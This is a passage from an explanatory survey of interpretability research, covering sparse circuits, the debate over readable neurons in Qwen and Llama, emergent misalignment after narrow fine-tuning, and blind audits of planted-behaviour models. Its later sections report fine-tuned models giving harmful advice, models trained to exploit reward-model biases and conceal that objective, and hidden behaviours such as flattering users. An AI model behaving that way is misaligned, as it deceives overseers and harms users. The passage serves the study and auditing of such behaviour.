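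Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the model. Cutting the connections to roughly the number of original weights seriously damaged the model's performance. Nearly half of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference would not reduce the number much. Turner and colleagues conclude that researchers need better parts, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech. They expect similar interference between the pieces of a parameter decomposition.

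### Training models to be separable

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to decompose. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had few connections, which discouraged spreading a concept over many units.

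They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, fixing everything outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss. One of them decides whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
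2. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

The circuit has nine connections. Its four main parts have only 41 connections to the entire model, so a researcher could plausibly trace them all.

A second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a failure that nobody would have expected from the model's ordinary behaviour. The model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is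 good evidence on the third condition, because it concerned inputs unlike those used to find the explanation.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues do not expect to build leading models this way. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with maps between their activations. They then used the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to change the dense model's answer. This method could eventually help explain how dense models handle narrow but important tasks, though Gao and colleagues have so far tried it only on simple tasks.

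In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. The circuits are more doubtful, because the search for them can also find circuits that the model does not use. Drori (2026) showed this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which repeated the main experiment and again usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. For a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" one about a woman, the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

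In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Drori set removed units to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, but not necessarily against sparse training. A developer of parameter decomposition commented that a search can remove important units whose effects cancel, and recommended testing random or harmful combinations here too.

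### Description length

Researchers now have features, heads, weight pieces and sparse circuits to choose from, and no agreed way to compare them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the decomposition with the shortest total description. They start from a standard principle in statistics:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour

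A full list of the weights needs no corrections but is very long, and a short, vague explanation needs many. Because researchers can measure a network's behaviour exactly, Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a limit on the error first and then looking for the shortest explanation within it. The limit applies to each part as well as to the whole, so an explanation that gets the right output from the wrong parts fails.

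The example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection in the diagram counts as 16.

| Decomposition | Weights | Parts and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour part uses only its own inputs | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

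The last version is the shortest and also separates the two jobs. It is a fair replacement only if the colour part did not really depend on the shared result, which has to be checked using the limit on error.

A short description can still be hard to understand, because relating each part to familiar concepts takes effort. A more compact decomposition is therefore better only if the reduction in length outweighs any increase in this effort. Gauderis and colleagues cannot measure the effort directly. They rely on the conjecture that the regularities a capable model uses are mostly ones people can understand, and they say that compression will not help where this is false.

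By the same kind of count, parameter decomposition of the four-layer model shortens the description of a single prediction far more clearly than the description of the whole model. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The 205 pieces for an average token therefore take at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights in the layers. But all 9,972 pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original weights. Both counts leave out the corrections.

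## The dispute over single neurons in Qwen and Llama models

Researchers turned to sparse features, and later to pieces of weights, because they had given up on neurons, the most obvious parts of a network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that giving up on neurons was a mistake. He had helped find some of the evidence against them, which he now thinks the field misread. If he is right, language models already have parts that meet the first condition, and researchers don't need to train a second network to find them.

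### The case against neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah also found a circuit in which the network seemed to spread its representation of cars over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network stored car features wherever it had spare capacity. This was the first published example of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues later studied in toy models.

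Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". On its scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron of a one-layer language model scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

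These results show that neurons look mixed, but not why. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is not the only possible cause. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But this is not superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

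### Cammarata's explanation

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He now thinks the dog neurons were not storing information about cars, because no later part of the network uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, his new explanation of the other example is that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This explanation needs testing, because almost any two things have something in common. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures of other objects.

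Cammarata's experiments with image models are better evidence. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he blames on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. He trained a version with newer design features but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has neurons for particular kinds. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things the most.

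Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. Under superposition, an investigator who knows one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others, but if the neuron developed through recursive generalization, the others should be related to the known one.

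### Poles and thresholds

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output. The ReLU neurons described earlier never give negative outputs, but those in Qwen and Llama models multiply two numbers:

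output = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the second factor decides the sign:

| g · x | u · x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its output, to the residual stream, so its two poles push the stream in opposite directions. Describing the poles separately is reasonable, but it makes the neurons look cleaner. A neuron that responds to chess with its positive pole and to tax law with its negative one counts as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the older standard. If each pole has a 90% chance of being clean, independently of the other, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

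The estimate also depends on whether weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only strong activations count, and several related ones otherwise. An automatic tool also assigned this neuron some apparently unrelated jobs. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, counting strong activations. He warns against treating any such score as precise, and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers wanted one.

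The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools, units and standards for "one job", so the rise between them doesn't measure progress on a single scale.

### Measurements on a Qwen model

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim with more exact methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The team, which includes Cammarata, asked whether the model depends on a few strong activations, whether each neuron has a small number of roles, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

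To answer the first question, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.00, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The result means that an investigator can mostly ignore a neuron's weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret. It does not mean that most neurons are useless, because the remaining 7.8% of activations differ from token to token.

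Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. These connections are a better criterion than whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because they show what the neuron does in the model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

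AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, they would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

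In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage, meaning the most that any simulation could undo. As a hypothetical example, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of that, recovering 73% would undo 0.0058, or 58% of the whole damage. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because they had to work on new text.

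### Neurons in Llama

Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford had published independent evidence before Cammarata's essay, in the peer-reviewed conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). A block of neurons first computes one activation per neuron, then mixes these into an output for the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had often wrongly used the coordinates of that output, each of which combines thousands of neurons, instead of the activations. When they used the activations, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse features.

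The main test was whether Llama makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough. Llama kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when every other neuron was fixed at its average, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were fixed. But the test covers only the difference between two forms of a verb, and the averages supply whatever the sentences have in common. The attention heads also kept running, much as the neurons did in the GPT-2 study.

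Arora and colleagues also used Llama to repeat the state capitals experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed Llama's answer. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, the explanation needed no error terms.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and staff, went further in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also using Llama 3.1 8B. They answered three common objections to using neurons for interpretability by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

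The first objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. One Llama neuron is active both on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

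Another objection is that layers might represent the same concept in different ways, which would make it hard to follow a concept through the model. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this: they usually had to change many neurons to make Llama get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Llama therefore seems to store facts in the distributed way that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described, though an investigator may still be able to interpret the neurons one by one. Switching them off one by one would be less informative, because Llama usually still gets the fact right when a single neuron is off.

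### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test kept each model's loss within the same 2.9% of its original value and counted how many neurons it needed per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high:

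| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

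The post also counted the neurons in Goodfire's model again. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but had left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss.

The title is stronger than these counts support. A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token, and each of them could still have a clear function. The counts may also be too high, because a strong activation can have little effect on the output, so keeping the strongest neurons is not the most efficient way to choose them. The counts do show that "sparse" is a relative term, since a full explanation of one prediction would involve far more neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest.

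The router in a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, any neuron there will seem to specialize in numbers. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has yet reported this check for Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Routing can't explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B or Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, because both models are dense.

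In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what text Goodfire had used to test neurons, and proposed trying gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Haiku's transcoder did badly on such unusual text. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

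### The weight of the evidence

Several participants have a stake in the outcome. Goodfire's business is interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other side, inneratom-ai was posting on the forum LessWrong for the first time, under a username with no track record.

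A study's design is a better guide to its reliability than its author is. Anyone can repeat the neuron counts, because the models are public and the procedure is mechanical. The verb agreement results were also peer reviewed and tested on held-out sentences, though they cover a narrow task. Cammarata's 90% is the weakest of the main figures, because it depends on a judgement about what counts as one job. A follow-up by inneratom-ai is supposed to test that figure by labelling neurons.

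The peer-reviewed paper *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides evidence against neurons. It compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata's explanation of InceptionV1 suggests that AlexNet's old architecture might have caused this result as well, in which case it would be weak evidence about current language models.

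### From neurons to a whole model

Other researchers mostly discussed how much would follow if Cammarata were right. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he also found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

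Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. Every transistor in the 6502 has a simple, known job, but Jonas and Kording could not explain the processor from its transistors. Readable neurons would meet the first condition but would not show that the third, recombination, is met. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Superposition may also return at this stage. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the need to compress information is much greater in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so most of their directions must overlap. She also notes that when Goodfire's researchers split the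 weights of a small model, they found fewer working pieces in its blocks of neurons than there were neurons. If she is right, each neuron could have a clear meaning while many connections between neurons are accidental, like the interference weights in Anthropic's one-layer model.

Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons from their descriptions and measured how much of the damage from losing a neuron its simulation could repair. To test recombination, an investigator could replace thousands of neurons with simulations at once and check whether the model still gives the same answers, including on the unusual text that testingthewaters listed. The errors might largely cancel, or they might build up from layer to layer, as they did in the replacement model for Haiku.

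## Emergent misalignment after narrow training

Even a correct description of every neuron in a language model might not reveal what the neurons do together. Unforeseen behaviour is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle, and weakly emergent if someone could have derived it but nobody did in advance. A neural network's outputs are at most weakly emergent, because anyone with the weights can calculate them by running the network.

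Weak emergence can still be a serious obstacle. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. His main argument concerns broken symmetry. In an essay for the American Institute of Physics (1991), he explained that many simple objects together can lose the symmetry of the forces that govern them. For example, the forces that align neighbouring iron atoms favour no particular direction, yet most of the atoms in an iron magnet point the same way. Physicists can now explain this from the atoms, but people had known about magnets for more than two thousand years before physicists could explain them.

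### Sudden abilities

In machine learning, "emergent" usually has a narrower meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Multi-step reasoning is a common example.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a test counts it only if all ten are right, and errors are independent:

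| Accuracy per token | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but someone who saw only the second column would think it learned the task suddenly. Anyone who measured accuracy per token could have predicted the improvement.

This explains only some of the reported jumps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. Someone who understood the task well enough could calculate that minimum in advance.

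### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known surprise of this kind came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as a program that copies a file and then lets anyone on the computer change it, and none mentioned the flaw.

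The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. An expanded version of the paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

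To measure the effect, they asked eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers, 20% scored below 30, compared with none of the original model's. The eight questions were selected, and Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a list of 48 questions fixed in advance.

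Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The flawed code was therefore not enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad effect, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

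Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples matters, but this may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the model gave harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, and 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the ordinary version.

The effect is generally stronger in more capable models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini gave almost none. The *Nature* version shows that a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, can also become misaligned, so safety training is not the cause. Requiring answers as Python code brought out misalignment even in models that had seemed unaffected.

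Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Researchers already had large dictionaries of features for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but these had not led anyone to expect it.

### A feature for toxic characters

Four months later, decomposition helped explain the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, first showed that wrong advice about health, law or car repair also makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

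1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They looked at the text that activated each of the ten.

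The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss during fine-tuning because it makes bad code or bad advice more likely, but the same character also behaves badly on other subjects. Similarly, the network of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart learned that chimpanzees like onions and generalized this to gorillas.

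With 2.1 million features to search, the team was likely to find some that produced harmful answers. More impressively, the same feature worked across models fine-tuned on different subjects, and the rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) later found similar features in four models with public weights, and steering with them produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The web pages that best matched these features often contained stories about villains.

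Nadaf looked for the characters in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences lay along similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment does not show that the broad effect can be separated from the narrow one.

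### One direction or several

Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that different harmful fine-tunes converge on one direction in activation space. To find each model's direction, they subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. These directions were very similar for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and removing one model's direction from another reduced the second model's misalignment.

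Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be about 1 in 1,000. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

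| Training subject | Harmful answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads clearly matter, at least on the nine questions used, but a good deal of the medical model's misalignment came from somewhere else.

The shared direction does not extend to every kind of training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions from medical advice and insecure code in an Olmo model and found a similarity of about −0.04, essentially none. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so an auditor who did this on the assumption that one direction controlled all such misalignment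 would have made the model worse.

Emergent misalignment may not be a single behaviour, either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect can depend on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests it may partly reflect quirks of the data and the tests.

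### Explanation and prediction

The persona account passes some demanding tests, but researchers developed it after seeing the results. The third condition also requires correct predictions about new situations.

OpenAI's team came closest to this by mixing harmful examples with good ones. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were harmful, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Harmful answers appeared when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature gave an early warning, but only because the team already knew which of 2.1 million features to watch. They also ranked features by how much their activity on the training examples changed, without using the misalignment test. The important ones were among the top 100, a manageable list. An auditor would still have to work out which of them mattered,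 and the team did not test whether this could be done without knowing the bad behaviour in advance.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions would draw harmful answers from a fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question's activations lay from the average for the training data. Questions closer to the training data produced worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be perfect). The correlation is substantial, but they reported the best layer for each model and averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, both of which make it look stronger. The distance also did not predict what happened when they reworded a question or added random tokens to it.

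Predicting whether a dataset will cause a problem at all is a more useful test for developers. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built such a test from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method scored 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets. It has an AI agent inspect the data and rate how strongly and broadly they encourage misbehaviour, then combines the ratings with results from earlier training runs.

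This method does not examine the target model's activations or weights, so the result shows that someone can predict a good deal of emergent misalignment without knowing the model's parts. It doesn't show that decomposition is useless for forecasting, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the method with ones that examine activations or weights. The forecasts cover misbehaviour that researchers already knew to look for, measured with multiple-choice questions, and they are far from reliable.

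### Groups of models

Groups of models can also behave in ways that tests of each model don't reveal. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chose a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups nevertheless settled on a shared name. They also favoured particular names, even where agents tested individually had shown no preference.

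A simple invented model shows how this can happen. Agents choose between two names, A and B, and remember only their last round. An agent with no memory picks each name half the time. After a match, it repeats the name. After a mismatch, it picks A 55% of the time. In a large group, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and to about 96% after 30. This is weak emergence, since the result follows from how single agents respond to a mismatch. But an auditor who tested agents only with empty memories would miss the bias toward A. Even an auditor who knew to test the response to a mismatch would need about 400 trials to distinguish 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

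The choice of a name is harmless, and the experiment does not show that dangerous behaviour arises in the same way. It does show that an audit of one model covers only the inputs the auditor tried, while a model in a group also receives whatever the others produce. The researchers also found that a committed minority of agents could switch a whole group to a different name, so agents that had passed an audit could change their behaviour because of others that had not.

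Assume-guarantee reasoning would require checking that each model's outputs stay safe for the others to read, even after many rounds of interaction. Without a precise definition of "safe", auditors also have to test the models as a group, with the same models, memory and communication rules the group will have in use.

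## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor who tests a model and finds nothing wrong cannot tell from this alone whether the model is sound or the test is weak. Researchers therefore test their auditing methods on models in which they have planted faults. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and to hide it. Another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The first group knows the right answer, so it can score the second group's findings. Researchers call a model trained this way a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

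### The hidden objective

In March 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of these biases, including that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to Kotlin programs that use nullable types (variables that may be empty). Marks and colleagues then trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

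Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the teams' success to inspecting which features were active. *Diff Mining* describes another way to find the objective, by comparing the scores for possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The tokens that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", and "AI" points to the theme common to all 52 biases.

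People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025 *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same exercise 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the agents probably often failed in similar ways, or the pooling missed some right answers.

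*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model for others to practise on. Newer tools may make such investigations easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool made from two copies of a model, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Agents with this tool did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The tool describes a whole activation at once, so it can help an auditor without dividing the model into parts.

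### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained the 56 models in *AuditBench* to cover a wider range of faults. Most of their results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

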